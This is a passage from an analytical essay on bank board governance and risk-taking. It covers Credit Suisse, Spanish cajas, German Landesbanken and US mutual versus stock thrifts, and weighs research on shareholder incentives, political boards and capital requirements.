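Becht and colleagues argue that most reforms after 2008 misdiagnosed the problem. In their view, bank directors are competent but have the wrong objective. Official inquiries such as Britain's Walker Review blamed short-term thinking and passive shareholders, and governments responded by giving shareholders votes on pay, delaying bonuses and asking for better-qualified directors. But a banker who must hold shares for five years still gains if the bank's assets become more volatile, and better qualifications don't change whom a director serves.

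The main case is Credit Suisse. A 2013 referendum had given shareholders of Swiss companies binding votes on executive pay. After losses in 2015 and 2016, Credit Suisse's shareholders cast nearly 40 percent of their votes against the pay report. The board consulted them and redesigned the bonuses. It removed capital ratios from the long-term targets, added measures of profitability, and raised the chief executive's minimum shareholding from 350,000 to 500,000 shares. Opposition fell below 20 percent for the next two years.

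In March 2021 Credit Suisse lost $5 billion when Archegos, an investment fund it had lent to, collapsed. It also had to close funds holding $10 billion of clients' money because of their links to Greensill, a finance company. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, found that managers had overruled or ignored risk officers. The chair of the board's risk committee resigned hours before shareholders were due to vote on his re-election, and only 53 percent of votes supported the pay report. Clients withdrew 138 billion Swiss francs in the last three months of 2022, and in March 2023 the authorities arranged an emergency takeover by UBS, the other large Swiss bank.

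The bonus redesign is the best evidence for Becht and colleagues' argument, because the board removed a protection for creditors while responding to shareholders. The board later reconsidered, and from 2022 executives could lose their share awards if capital fell too low.

The rest of the case is less convincing. Risk-shifting requires losses that exceed the shareholders' stake, and Becht and colleagues acknowledge that Credit Suisse had adequate capital to the very end. Its shareholders therefore bore the Archegos loss and had good reason to want the bank to demand more collateral from the fund, as some competitors had. Becht and colleagues answer that shareholders objected only because the risks had turned out badly. That may be true, but simple mismanagement would have led to the same votes.

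Pay at Credit Suisse also looks like evidence of a conflict between managers and shareholders, which Becht and colleagues consider the lesser problem. Over ten years the bank paid more than 33 billion francs in bonuses and other variable pay while making a total loss of 2.1 billion. Becht and colleagues believe shareholders approved this to keep staff who could earn outsized returns. The approval could just as easily mean that shareholders had little real control despite their votes.

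Credit Suisse failed despite close supervision. FINMA, the Swiss regulator, had placed it in the highest category of supervision by 2020, but had about 40 full-time staff to watch Credit Suisse and UBS together. Swiss law gave FINMA no say in the bank's strategy, and FINMA could assess directors only after the bank had chosen them. Unlike UBS, Credit Suisse had come through 2008 without state support, so it belonged to the group of large banks at which Vallascas and colleagues found no change in what independent directors did.

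### Seats for creditors and deposit insurers

If directors serve whoever appoints them, changing who appoints them should change their decisions. Becht and colleagues propose letting deposit insurers choose some of a bank's directors. A deposit insurer pays when a bank fails but gains nothing when a bank's gamble succeeds. An insurer such as the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also employs people who understand bank balance sheets.

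Becht and colleagues take their model from Safran, a French aerospace and defence company. The French state owns about 11 percent of Safran but has special rights because of its interest in national defence. French law lets the state appoint some directors outright and nominate others for election by shareholders. Shareholders can remove a nominated director but not an appointed one. A deposit insurer could have either power, and Becht and colleagues think that even a minority of board seats would help.

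A minority of directors could raise objections and report what they learned, but they couldn't stop much on their own. With three of twelve seats, the insurer's directors would need four others to form a majority against a proposal. To block decisions without those votes, they would need a veto over particular ones, such as large dividends.

Directors with a veto might block worthwhile projects. Suppose a bank with assets of $250 and debts of $200 can spend $60 on a project that pays $150 or nothing, with equal odds. On average, the project adds $15 of value, but shareholders gain $20 while creditors lose $5, because failure would leave only $190 to repay them. A director who represents creditors or their insurer has good reason to vote against it. Becht and colleagues write that a systemically important bank should ideally have no chance of failing, but a bank could come close to that only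 by refusing many loans worth making.

Appointing bank directors would also be difficult for many countries' deposit insurers because they have few staff, so Becht and colleagues would expand them. They warn that politicians could take control of the appointments, as happened at Italian banks in the 1980s. An insurer that also supervised the bank might hesitate to criticise decisions approved by directors it had appointed. Brandão Marques and colleagues want regulators to consider board seats for creditors too, perhaps for holders of bonds that convert into shares when a bank is in trouble, but they say the idea needs thorough analysis first.

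Becht and colleagues would also change executives' pay to include bonds that lose their value if the bank fails. Holders of such bonds at Credit Suisse lost all $17 billion, while UBS paid shareholders something for their shares. Credit Suisse had been paying executives partly in Contingent Capital Awards, which resemble these bonds. Its 2022 reform capped the combined total of cash and these awards at 2 million francs per executive and required at least 70 percent of variable pay to be in shares. The awards had not prevented the Archegos loss, though they may have been too small relative to executives' shareholdings to make a difference.

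The larger studies support only part of this argument. Becht and colleagues suggest that independent directors may have encouraged risk by passing on shareholders' demands, and they cite Erkens and colleagues' finding that firms with more independent boards had poor returns during the crisis. But Erkens and colleagues did not detect extra risk at those firms before the crisis, and in the IMF data more independent boards were associated with less risk on average. The IMF results on pay fit the theory better, but only during the crisis, when banks were weak.

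The results of Vallascas and colleagues could support either side. Independent directors at rescued banks became more careful while shareholders still usually elected bank boards, so changing what directors aim for may not require new seats. But the directors became more careful only after governments had paid for a rescue, and Becht and colleagues mainly criticize supervisors for acting too late.

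### More capital as an alternative

Anat Admati, Martin Hellwig and Richard Portes explain the American bank failures of 2023 similarly but, according to Becht and colleagues, prefer a different remedy: much higher capital requirements and tighter supervision. More equity makes bad gambles less attractive to shareholders, as in the IMF's payoff example, whoever sits on the board.

Becht and colleagues object that regulators would have to set the right level, resist lobbying and act promptly, and that they have repeatedly failed to do so. FINMA needed about six years to make PostFinance, another Swiss bank, hold extra capital against interest-rate changes, because the bank kept challenging the requirement in court. Shareholders also have good reason to resist. When the Italian bank UniCredit sold €7.5 billion of new shares in January 2012 to meet a European target, its existing shareholders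 lost about 28 percent in five trading days, even counting the value of their rights to buy the new shares.

Banks can also meet a higher capital ratio without raising money. A bank with $8 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 8 percent. It can reach 10 percent by raising $2 billion or by cutting those assets by $20 billion, perhaps by lending less. Most of the 31 European banks that fell short of the target in 2011 shrank, cut dividends or sold assets. A regulator could avoid some of this by requiring a fixed amount of new capital instead of a ratio.

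Becht and colleagues also say that Credit Suisse shows the limits of capital, because depositors fled a bank that met every requirement. But the capital requirements it met were far lower than those Admati and her co-authors want. Depositors who doubt a bank's managers have less reason to run if shareholders can absorb much larger losses.

Creditor seats also depend on capable officials, who must choose good directors and defend them against the bank's lobbying. Higher capital is the safer main remedy for risk-shifting, because it changes what shareholders want and doesn't rely on a minority of directors winning votes. A deposit insurer's directors could still help with problems that capital ratios don't reveal, such as Silicon Valley Bank's long period without a chief risk officer.

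## Spanish cajas and German Landesbanken: boards appointed by politicians and stakeholders

Spain's savings banks, the cajas, had no shareholders, and Germany's large regional banks, the Landesbanken, belonged mainly to federal states and local savings banks. Politicians held many of the board seats at both. After 2008, nearly all the cajas had to merge, restructure or accept a rescue, and German taxpayers had to rescue several Landesbanken. This record counts against Becht and colleagues' argument that shareholder pressure is the main reason banks take dangerous risks, since that argument implies these banks should have been safer than their private rivals.

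The losses have four possible explanations, which call for different remedies. Politicians may have steered loans towards their allies, or directors may not have understood what their banks were buying. The banks also had no private owner to discipline managers, and government guarantees let them borrow cheaply.

### How the directors got their seats

A caja was a private foundation with no shareholders, so it could keep its profits or spend them on social projects. Local governments, churches and welfare societies founded the first cajas about 200 years ago to collect ordinary people's savings and lend to small local businesses. By the 2000s, cajas made almost half of Spain's bank loans.

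A 1985 law gave depositors 44 percent of the votes at each caja, local governments 40 percent, founders 11 percent and employees 5 percent (Illueca, Norden and Udell 2013, *When Good Intentions Go Wrong*). Several regions later gave their own governments a share, usually by reducing the local governments' share.

No group had a formal majority, but politicians with 40 percent of the votes needed the support of only a quarter of the depositors' representatives to win a vote. Those representatives were chosen by lottery, so they had no organisation behind them, and deposit insurance gave them little reason to worry about risk.

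Politicians also held seats meant for other people. Cuñat and Garicano (2010), in *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?*, looked up board members' party memberships and past posts, and found that most cajas had more politicians on the board than the formal appointments suggested. The correlation between the share of seats that governments filled and the share that politicians held was only 0.32.

The directors' legal duty was to earn the best long-term return for the foundation, but in practice chairmen's jobs depended on regional politics. The working paper *Liberalization, Bank Governance, and Risk Taking* (Illueca, Norden and Udell, 2011) reports that cajas replaced their chairmen and chief executives significantly more often after regional elections that changed the ruling party.

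In Germany, politicians sat on Landesbank boards because the banks were publicly owned. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia, its municipalities and its savings banks owned WestLB, for example. Employees elect some members of a German supervisory board, and the owners choose the rest. Public owners often chose ministers and senior officials.

Most of these directors held no executive post at the bank, and many would have passed the usual tests of independence from management. Unlike most directors of large banks, they also did not answer to private shareholders.

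### Chairmen's backgrounds and bad loans

Spanish house prices more than doubled in real terms between 1999 and 2007. By the end of 2008, property developers and builders owed lenders of all kinds almost €500 billion, equal to half of Spain's yearly output. But some cajas had been far more careful than others. Property loans ranged from 13 to 44 percent of lending from one caja to another in 2007, and bad loans, on which borrowers had stopped paying on time, ranged from 1.75 to 7.4 percent by July 2009.

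Cuñat and Garicano asked whether the chairman's background could explain the difference. Chairmen of cajas had important executive duties, regardless of the statutes. Only a third of the most recent chairmen had any postgraduate education, and half had previously worked in banking. Because a loan book takes years to build, Cuñat and Garicano averaged the backgrounds of everyone who had chaired each caja since 2001, weighted by years in the post. The table shows their estimates, in percentage points, from considering all three features together and adjusting for size.

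| Chairman's background | Property loans as a share of lending, 2007 | Bad loans as a share of lending, July 2009 | Return on assets, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate education | −5.9 | −1.0 | +0.21 |
| Banking experience | −6.5 | −1.2 | +0.17 (could be chance) |
| Earlier political office | −2.6 (could be chance) | +0.8 (borderline) | +0.16 (borderline) |

These differences are large relative to the average bad-loan rate of about 4 percent. For a small caja, the estimates imply bad loans of about 2.1 percent under an experienced chairman with a postgraduate degree and no political past, and 5.1 percent under a former politician with neither the experience nor the degree. Cuñat and Garicano describe this as a rise from 4 to 7 percent at an average caja, but that would be right only if the average caja already had the best kind of chairman.

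They calculate that, if their estimates are causal, having the best kind of chairman at every caja would have reduced bad loans by €16 billion and eventual losses by about €10 billion. They measured bad loans in the summer of 2009, before many property loans failed, so the final figure could have been much higher.

Cajas with better-educated chairmen earned more in 2006 and also had fewer bad loans in 2009. This helps to rule out the explanation that less-educated chairmen took a reasonable gamble on property and were unlucky, because such a gamble should have paid well during the boom. That explanation fits former politicians better, because their cajas earned more before the crisis and lost more in it. But their cajas had not lent more on property, so it is unclear what the gamble would have been.

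The evidence comes from only 30 to 43 cajas, depending on the measure, and the chairmen were not randomly assigned. Careless regional politicians might choose an unqualified chairman and also press their caja to lend to local builders. The bad-loan estimates also leave out Caja Castilla-La Mancha, where 17.3 percent of loans were bad. Cuñat and Garicano exclude it because the Bank of Spain had taken it over and, they think, counted bad loans more strictly than the cajas did. That is a fair reason, but the exclusion removes the worst failure in the data. With this caja included, the estimate for postgraduate education is no longer distinguishable from zero.

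### Political boards with good loan books

The rest of the board mattered less than its reputation would suggest. Cuñat and Garicano found no clear relationship between the share of seats that governments filled and either property lending or bad loans. Boards on which founders had more seats did better. An extra 11 percentage points for founders was associated with about half a point fewer bad loans. (The paper's text puts the fall at 4.9 points, which is more than the average caja had to lose.)

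When Cuñat and Garicano counted actual politicians instead of formal seats, they found that the more political boards had lent less on property. Most of this result came from three Basque cajas, which were among the most cautious lenders in Spain even though politicians dominated their boards. Once the researchers controlled for whether a caja was Basque, a share of politicians ten percentage points higher was associated with a share of bad loans about a quarter of a percentage point higher.

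Two rival cajas in Andalusia show the same pattern on a small scale. Parties and their allies held about 65 percent of the seats at Unicaja and 45 percent at CajaSur. Unicaja's chairman since 1991, Braulio Medel, had a doctorate in economics and had worked in regional government. CajaSur's last three chairmen were Catholic priests trained in theology. In 2009 bad loans were 2.9 percent of lending at Unicaja and 7.8 percent at CajaSur. CajaSur's founding body had links to the Church, so giving founders influence did not always make a caja cautious either.

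Cuñat and Garicano conclude that the cajas suffered from a lack of professional skill, not from politics. The two are hard to separate cleanly, because politicians helped choose the chairmen. A party that uses chairmanships as retirement posts for its members will tend to appoint people who know little about lending.

### Lending outside the home region

Evidence on individual borrowers counts more strongly against the politicians. Spanish law used to confine cajas to their home areas. Spain removed the last of these limits in 1988, after the cajas lobbied to compete with commercial banks on equal terms. Between 1992 and 2004 the number of caja branches in new provinces more than tripled, while commercial banks closed a fifth of their branches.

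*Liberalization and Risk-Taking* (Illueca, Norden and Udell, 2014) uses this expansion to study how governance affected lending. The researchers matched companies to their banks and looked at each company's accounts in the year before it took on a new lender. They compared companies that started borrowing from a caja based in another province with companies that chose a commercial bank or a local caja. Those that chose a caja from another province were weaker, with average equity of 30 percent of assets, against 34 percent in the comparison group. They also had a lower average Z-score, which here measures the safety of the borrower rather than the bank.

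Illueca and colleagues then grouped the expanding cajas by political ties. The table shows the coefficients from their 2013 summary as changes in odds.

| Caja from another province | Increase in the odds of gaining a borrower whose Z-score is one point lower | Increase in the borrower's odds of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| No regional government on its board | 3% (could be chance) | 15% |
| Regional government on its board, different party governing the borrower's region | 13% | 25% |
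| Regional government on its board, same party governing both regions | 20% | 40% |

The bankruptcy data cover 1997 to 2009, and the estimates adjust for each borrower's Z-score, industry and other features. The effects were even stronger in a separate analysis of builders and property developers.

Being new to a market does not easily explain why the cajas had riskier borrowers. Newcomers may attract borrowers whom local banks have turned away, but foreign banks entering Spain faced the same problem, and their borrowers were about as safe as those of domestic commercial banks. Inexperience also does not easily explain the party pattern, since a caja should not know less about a new region just because a different party governs it.

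The pattern could have another cause, since regions that elect the same party may have similar economies or closer business ties. Cajas without a regional government on the board also picked borrowers who failed more often, so political influence explains only part of the problem. The statement in the 2013 summary's text that the effect disappears at these cajas is too strong.

An earlier natural experiment supports the same conclusion. In *The Effect of Government Ownership on Bank Profitability*, Fernández, Fonseca and González studied cajas after the 1985 law gave local and regional governments more influence at many of them. Risk rose, with the largest increases at the cajas where governments gained the most influence, and profits did not change.

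Politics can also weaken a bank without anyone asking for a particular loan. According to an LSE summary of his research, Garicano and two American colleagues describe a "political credit cycle". During a boom almost every loan gets repaid, so it is hard to tell a good chairman from a lucky one. Politicians can therefore appoint friends without consequences, and the friends' easy lending feeds the boom. Santos (2014) likewise argues that Spain's very low level of bad loans before 2007 hid the flaws in how the cajas were governed.

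### Finance experience on German boards

German state-owned banks lost much of their money on American mortgages, which do not help politicians please local voters. Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, point out that favouritism towards local borrowers should have kept these banks out of the American market. They instead blame the directors' lack of financial knowledge.

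"Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence" covers the 29 German banks with more than €40 billion in assets and classes 13 of them as state-owned. It answers 14 yes-or-no questions about each of 593 supervisory board members: three on education, six on finance experience and five on management experience. The table covers the directors who represented owners.

| | Private banks | State-owned banks |
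|---|---|---|
| Had worked in a bank | 37% | 14% |
| Had worked in financial markets | 37% | 10% |
| Had worked in US financial markets | 21% | 3% |
| Average finance score, out of 6 | 1.51 | 0.39 |

The finance score counts some experience several times. Someone who traded bonds in New York in 1995 earns one point for working in financial markets, another for doing so after 1990, a third for doing so in the United States and a fourth for doing so in the United States after 1990, while a director who spent thirty years lending to small companies earns only one point. The score therefore measures familiarity with trading more than knowledge of banking in general. That may make it suitable for studying a crisis in mortgage securities, but it would be a poor guide to which directors could have spotted bad property loans in Spain.

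Hau and Thum collected losses at 25 of the banks from the start of 2007 to September 2008. State-owned banks lost an average of 1.70 percent of their assets and private banks 0.43 percent. Much of that gap comes from IKB, which lent to medium-sized companies and lost 10.2 percent. Hau and Thum class IKB as state-owned because KfW, a government development bank, was its largest shareholder, but KfW held only 38 percent before the losses. Without IKB, the state-owned average falls to 0.93 percent, still about twice the private figure.

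The end date also makes the private banks look better than they were. Hypo Real Estate, a private property lender, had lost only 0.35 percent of its assets by this count, but it needed one of Germany's largest rescues that autumn.

Banks whose directors had more finance experience lost less. Hau and Thum's estimates imply that losses were about 40 percent lower where the board's average finance experience was one standard deviation higher. This result is statistically significant, but with 25 banks they could not tell which kind of finance experience mattered. Education and management experience made no detectable difference.

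Reckless chief executives might have chosen inexperienced directors. To address this, Hau and Thum predicted each board's finance experience from state ownership and the share of political appointees, neither of which a chief executive controls. The link between inexperience and losses remained, which is reasonable evidence that such choices did not cause the pattern. The result can't show that inexperience caused the losses, because state ownership could also have raised them through cheap guaranteed borrowing, political pressure or an inattentive owner.

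Minton and colleagues found the opposite at large American banks, where those with more financial experts on their boards had larger losses. Experts may have helped more in Germany because the other directors knew less about finance. A former trader who joins a board of ministers may stop purchases that the other directors don't understand.

### Cheap borrowing before the guarantees ended

For decades, German public authorities guaranteed the debts of Landesbanken and savings banks, so these banks could borrow very cheaply. Private banks complained of unfair competition, and in 2001 Germany had to give up the guarantees to comply with European Union competition rules. Under a transitional deal, the guarantees still covered debts that a bank took on before July 2005, as long as it repaid them by 2015.

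The deal gave the Landesbanken four years to borrow cheaply. Suppose a bank could borrow for ten years at 4 percent with the guarantee and expected to pay 4.3 percent without it. Borrowing €10 billion before the deadline would save it €30 million a year, but it would then have to invest the €10 billion, probably far more than sound local companies wanted to borrow. Illueca and colleagues describe research by Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, which found that the Landesbanken greatly increased their borrowing in those years and put a disproportionate share of the money into risky assets such as American mortgage securities.

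Hau and Thum reject this explanation because the state-owned banks had borrowed less relative to their equity than the private ones. Their ratio of assets to equity averaged 40, compared with 60 for the private banks. This comparison is weak because three private mortgage lenders with ratios above 120 pull up the private average, and because the ratio doesn't measure how risky a bank's assets were. A guarantee can encourage a bank to choose riskier assets without borrowing more.

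But the deadline can't explain everything. Public owners had already put almost €9 billion of new capital into the Landesbanken between 1991 and 2005, often after heavy losses. WestLB lost money on currency trading in 1973, soon after it was founded. It lost money again in the Russian crisis of 1998, and almost €4 billion more in 2003. The Landesbanken also earned low profits in ordinary years, perhaps because they weren't especially good at any line of business. Hau and Thum suggest that these low profits pushed managers towards investments with higher yields.

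Local German savings banks lost their guarantees at the same time and became more careful. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, found that the savings banks stopped lending to their riskiest customers and charged the others more. The average loan shrank by 17.5 percent. This supports the theory that guarantees encourage risk. A Landesbank could delay that adjustment by raising years of guaranteed funding on the bond market in advance, which would have been harder for a small bank that relied on local deposits.

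### Owners who could not or did not intervene

Investors can sell a listed bank's shares when they distrust its managers, and a buyer can take over the bank and replace them. Neither could happen at a caja, so its managers could expand for years without any outsider valuing the business. A caja short of capital couldn't sell ordinary shares and had to rely on its profits, other kinds of finance or the state.

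The Landesbanken did have owners, who had a lot to lose. WestLB's owners had to provide €5 billion in guarantees during the crisis, and Sachsen LB cost the state of Saxony €2.73 billion, according to INSEAD Knowledge. But the ministers and officials on the boards were risking money that belonged to taxpayers and savings banks. A director who studied mortgage securities in her own time would have saved money for the public but gained almost nothing herself.

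This explanation fits the gap between public and private banks better than the differences among the cajas. No caja had shareholders, yet the share of bad loans at the worst was about four times that at the best, even excluding Caja Castilla-La Mancha. Chairmen's skills and regional politics varied from one caja to another, so they can help explain which ones failed. The absence of an owner may explain why nobody stopped the failing ones.

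### Local savings banks and private property lenders

Political boards did not always lead to disaster. Municipalities and counties own Germany's local savings banks, and politicians sit on their boards too, but none of the four banks that Hau and Thum list as needing a public rescue early in the crisis was a local savings bank. The law confines each savings bank to its home region, and they typically do no international business, which was a great advantage. They still suffered indirectly because many part-owned Landesbanken.

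The cajas had operated under similar territorial limits for most of their history, until Spain removed the limits and left the boards largely unchanged. Illueca and colleagues sensibly conclude that a government should check how banks are governed before it removes a rule that restrains them. A territorial limit is a crude safeguard because it ties a bank's fate to one local economy, but it works even when directors understand little and politicians want the bank to grow.

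Private Spanish banks also lent heavily on property. The average caja had about €20 billion of loans, 28 percent of them in property, so 45 cajas would have held roughly €250 billion of the €500 billion owed by developers and builders. Commercial banks must have lent most of the rest. Shareholders did not keep private banks out of Spain's property bubble, so political boards were not solely responsible for it.

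Private banks survived the crisis better than the cajas. Five of the eight banks that failed Europe's 2011 stress tests were cajas or their subsidiaries, while Spain's largest private banks did well. This was partly because the private banks lent better, but the largest ones also had profitable businesses abroad and could raise capital by selling shares. Because these advantages help a bank absorb losses, they can make it look better governed than a caja with equally bad loans.

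By July 2012, 43 of the 45 cajas had gone through restructuring, and mergers had left only 12. Over the following months, the euro area's rescue fund lent Spain about €41 billion to recapitalise its banks, most of it for former cajas, on top of earlier help from Spain's own restructuring fund. The drop from 45 to 12 overstates how many had failed, because some sound cajas also merged. *Good and Bad Banks?* (García-Cestona and Sagarra, 2014) explains that even the soundest had to become commercial banks.

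### What replaced the shareholders

Caja directors could not get rich from a rising share price, so they lacked the option-like incentive that makes shareholders gamble. But shareholders of a bank with plenty of equity also have good reason to stop bad bets, since they would bear most of the loss. A caja's losses fell first on the foundation's future social spending and then on the state, and nobody with much to lose had enough votes to stop the bad bets.

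Without pressure from shareholders, managers can also choose how much risk to take. The American managers whom Gormley and Matsa studied took less risk once they were protected from takeovers. Many heads of cajas instead expanded their banks, perhaps because the politicians who kept them in office liked larger banks that lent more locally. Removing shareholders' influence can therefore raise or lower risk, depending on what managers want and who can dismiss them.

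Both countries have tried to raise the standard of bank directors. Since 2009 German law has required a bank's supervisory board to have the knowledge and experience to do its job. Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, repeated the earlier survey for the 17 surviving banks and found only a slight improvement by 2023. Public banks remained well behind private ones in finance and management experience. The requirement was vague and weakly enforced, and BaFin, the German supervisor, had rejected very few candidates since 2010.

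Cuñat and Garicano proposed that someone with advanced knowledge of banking run a caja's bank, while a representative of the public, who need not be an expert, would run the foundation that spends the profits. This would keep politicians away from lending decisions and still give the public a say in how to use the money. But an expert chairman also needs a board that will question his loans and can dismiss him for reckless ones. At the cajas, chairmen were more likely to lose their posts when the regional government changed hands, regardless of how well they had lent.

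## Mutual thrifts: boards without shareholders

The United States also had thousands of savings institutions without shareholders, but on average they lent more cautiously than rivals with shareholders. A thrift is a savings institution that makes mainly home loans. A mutual thrift formally belongs to its depositors, while a stock thrift belongs to shareholders. Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025), in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, point out that both kinds operate under the same regulations and differ only in their governance and their ability to raise capital from outsiders. Comparing them therefore shows the effect of shareholders on risk better than comparing a caja with a commercial bank.

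### Managers with little to gain

Depositors elect the board of a mutual savings and loan association. In *Conversions and Capital of Mutual Thrifts* (2012), Crofton, Dopico and Wilcox give the example of one vote for every $100 on deposit, up to a cap that thrifts usually set between 50 and 1,000 votes. Mutual savings banks, which philanthropists founded for working-class savers, traditionally had trustees who chose their own successors.

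In practice, managers control the thrift. Depositors typically either sign their votes over to the managers or don't vote, according to Balla and colleagues. Depositors also can't sell their stake, so no buyer can take over the thrift and replace the board. Managers are unlikely to lose their jobs unless the thrift is close to failure.

Suppose a thrift has assets of $100 million, insured deposits of $94 million and capital of $6 million. It can make a bet with equal odds of gaining or losing $10 million. Shareholders would end up with $16 million or nothing, so they would gain $2 million on average at the deposit insurer's expense. The manager of a mutual owns no shares. Her salary stays the same if the bet succeeds, but if it fails she loses a job worth, say, $1 million in future pay, so on average she loses $500,000. *Hedging and Coordinated Risk Management* (Schrand and Unal, 1998) compares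 such a salary to a risky loan, because it loses value as the employer takes more risk.

Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, emphasises a different reason for caution. A mutual's depositors own the profits as well as their deposits, so no separate shareholders can gain at their expense. This explains why depositors wouldn't want to gamble with their own savings, but insured depositors could still gain from risk at the insurer's expense. The managers' salaries are probably the better explanation, since depositors have little influence over lending.

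### What a conversion changes

A mutual becomes a stock thrift by selling shares to the public. Under rules dating from 1974, depositors have the first right to buy the shares but receive nothing free. If the thrift in the example sells $6 million of shares, the buyers will own a thrift with $12 million of equity, their own $6 million plus the $6 million the mutual had already saved. Katerina Simons, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reported in 1992 that fewer than 5 percent of depositors typically bought shares, while managers and directors bought 20 percent of the shares. At that rate, insiders in the example would pay $1.2 million for a claim on $2.4 million of equity.

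After a conversion, shareholders can pay managers in shares and options. If the thrift still had only $6 million of equity, the manager would need more than 25 percent of the shares to favour the bet, because her part of the $2 million gain would then exceed the $500,000 she expects to lose in pay. Options on a little over 10 percent of the shares, exercisable at the shares' current value, would have the same effect. A takeover threat could also change her mind by putting her job at risk if she refuses.

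The new capital has the opposite effect. With $12 million of equity, the same bet would leave shareholders with $22 million or $2 million, so they would bear the whole loss and gain nothing on average. A newly converted thrift has to grow, pay out its capital or find a larger bet before its shareholders can profit at the insurer's expense.

### The savings and loan crisis

Thrifts had lent for decades at fixed interest rates. When market rates rose sharply around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages. Crofton and colleagues report that the average capital of mutual thrifts fell from about 7 percent of assets in 1970 to 2.5 percent in 1982 and 1 percent in 1987. The government responded by relaxing capital standards and allowing thrifts to make commercial loans and invest directly in property. Insured depositors had little reason to object, and the insurer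 kept many failed thrifts open.

Schrand and Unal count 571 conversions from mutual to stock ownership from 1983 to 1988, compared with 130 in the previous eight years. Stock thrifts held 30 percent of the industry's assets at the end of 1982 and 74 percent at the end of 1988.

Esty compared stock and mutual thrifts from 1982 to 1988 and found that profits varied more at the stock thrifts. Thrifts that converted to stock ownership also moved into riskier assets, and their profits became more variable. *Corporate Ownership and the Thrift Crisis* (Cordell, Mac Donald and Wohar, 1993) covers savings and loans from 1981 to 1989. Its measures of risk include the share of assets in property and in lending outside a thrift's traditional business. Balla and colleagues report that it found stock thrifts riskier than mutuals, along with thrifts that had converted before 1980, when managers faced fewer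 restrictions after a conversion. The looser restrictions may have contributed to the early converts' greater risk, but those thrifts had also had more time to change their business.

Hermalin and Wallace (1994), in *The Determinants of Efficiency and Solvency in Savings and Loans*, found that inefficient thrifts were four and a half times as likely to fail later as efficient ones. Stock thrifts were less efficient than mutuals and more likely to fail, but both results reversed once Hermalin and Wallace adjusted for the lines of business each thrift had chosen.

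An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 60 of 100 stock thrifts lend to builders and 12 of those fail, while 1 of the other 40 fails. Of 100 mutuals, 20 lend to builders and 5 of those fail, while 4 of the other 80 fail. Stock thrifts fail at a lower rate both among thrifts that lend to builders (20% versus 25%) and among those that don't (2.5% versus 5%). But more stock thrifts than mutuals fail overall, 13 versus 9, because more of them lend to builders, which is riskier.

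If shareholders cause that choice, adjusting for it leaves the resulting harm out of the estimate, and the unadjusted result is a better guide to the deposit insurer's losses. Hermalin and Wallace suggest that stock thrifts are better at resolving conflicts between owners and managers but worse at resolving those between shareholders and depositors. They also found that some of the newly permitted businesses damaged both efficiency and solvency.

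A 1989 change in rescue policy provides another test. The government closed the thrifts' insolvent insurer and gave failed thrifts to an agency that initially had no power to keep them open. *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* (Sharma, 2022) uses difference-in-differences to compare how stock and mutual thrifts responded. Stock thrifts moved towards safe securities and away from loans on apartment buildings, while mutuals changed little. Sharma estimates that without the policy change, stock thrifts would have held $4.5 billion less in securities and lent $2.14 billion more.

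We would expect this if shareholders had been relying on rescues. However, Congress also tightened capital rules and other regulations in 1989. Those changes probably affected thrifts with riskier assets more, so they may account for some of the difference. Stock thrifts' construction lending also rose slightly relative to mutuals', which doesn't fit the rescue explanation.

### Did risk-loving managers choose to convert?

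The main objection to this evidence is selection, because the managers who converted may already have liked risk. Simons reached much the same conclusion about New England, where 128 thrifts converted after January 1983. The table compares mutuals with banks that converted in 1986 or 1987, using her figures for savings banks with more than $100 million in assets.

| Share of assets | Converters, 1985 | Converters, 1988 | Mutuals, 1985 | Mutuals, 1988 |
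|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction loans | 2.9% | 7.3% | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Loans on apartment buildings | 2.8% | 4.5% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Loans on other commercial property | 9.7% | 12.8% | 6.0% | 9.1% |
| Business loans | 4.8% | 7.4% | 3.7% | 5.1% |
| All four | 20.2% | 32.0% | 14.6% | 22.0% |

In 1985, before they converted, the converters already had 5.6 percentage points more of their assets in these risky loans than the mutuals did. The gap was 10 points by 1988, so conversion can explain at most 4.4 points of it. It may explain less, because risky lending grew by roughly half in both groups. In 1990 the converters wrote off 2.1 percent of their loans and the mutuals 0.8 percent.

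Risk-shifting doesn't easily explain the converters' behaviour either. In 1988 their equity was 10.6 percent of assets, compared with 8.7 percent at the mutuals, so their shareholders had plenty to lose. Simons blames pressure to earn a return on the new capital, along with overconfidence. At thrifts whose share price had fallen since conversion, insiders were more likely to buy additional shares than to sell, which they would probably not have done if they expected a collapse.

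Other before-and-after evidence suggests a larger role for conversion itself. In a companion paper, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting*, Esty followed two thrifts that were similar before 1983. One adopted a riskier strategy only after converting, and it eventually failed. By then, its controlling shareholders had received large payouts. A long-standing taste for risk doesn't easily explain this timing, though a single pair of thrifts can't show how common the pattern was.

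Schrand and Unal followed 81 larger thrifts that converted between 1984 and 1988. Their assets grew by 2.5 percent a quarter before conversion and 3.2 percent afterwards, compared with 1.7 percent at mutuals and 3.5 percent at established stock thrifts. Schrand and Unal measured credit risk by the share of assets in investment property. On this measure, the converted thrifts started well below established stock thrifts and had closed about 15 percent of the gap nine quarters after conversion. Their exposure to interest rates changed much faster, falling to the stock thrifts' level after five quarters, mainly because they hedged with derivatives.

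Conversion therefore raised credit risk and lowered interest-rate risk. Schrand and Unal argue that thrifts know more than other investors about their borrowers but not about future interest rates, so they had reason to hedge interest rates and take more credit risk. So mutuals were cautious mainly about credit, and they kept more of the interest-rate risk that had caused the industry's first wave of failures.

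Before-and-after comparisons can't rule out that managers converted because they had just decided to expand. Managers also had reasons to convert that had nothing to do with risk, including the chance to buy cheap shares. Even if conversion caused the extra risk, these studies can't show how much of it came from the board, because conversion also changed managers' pay, the threat of takeover and the thrift's capital, not just who the directors answered to.

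### The same pattern in 2008

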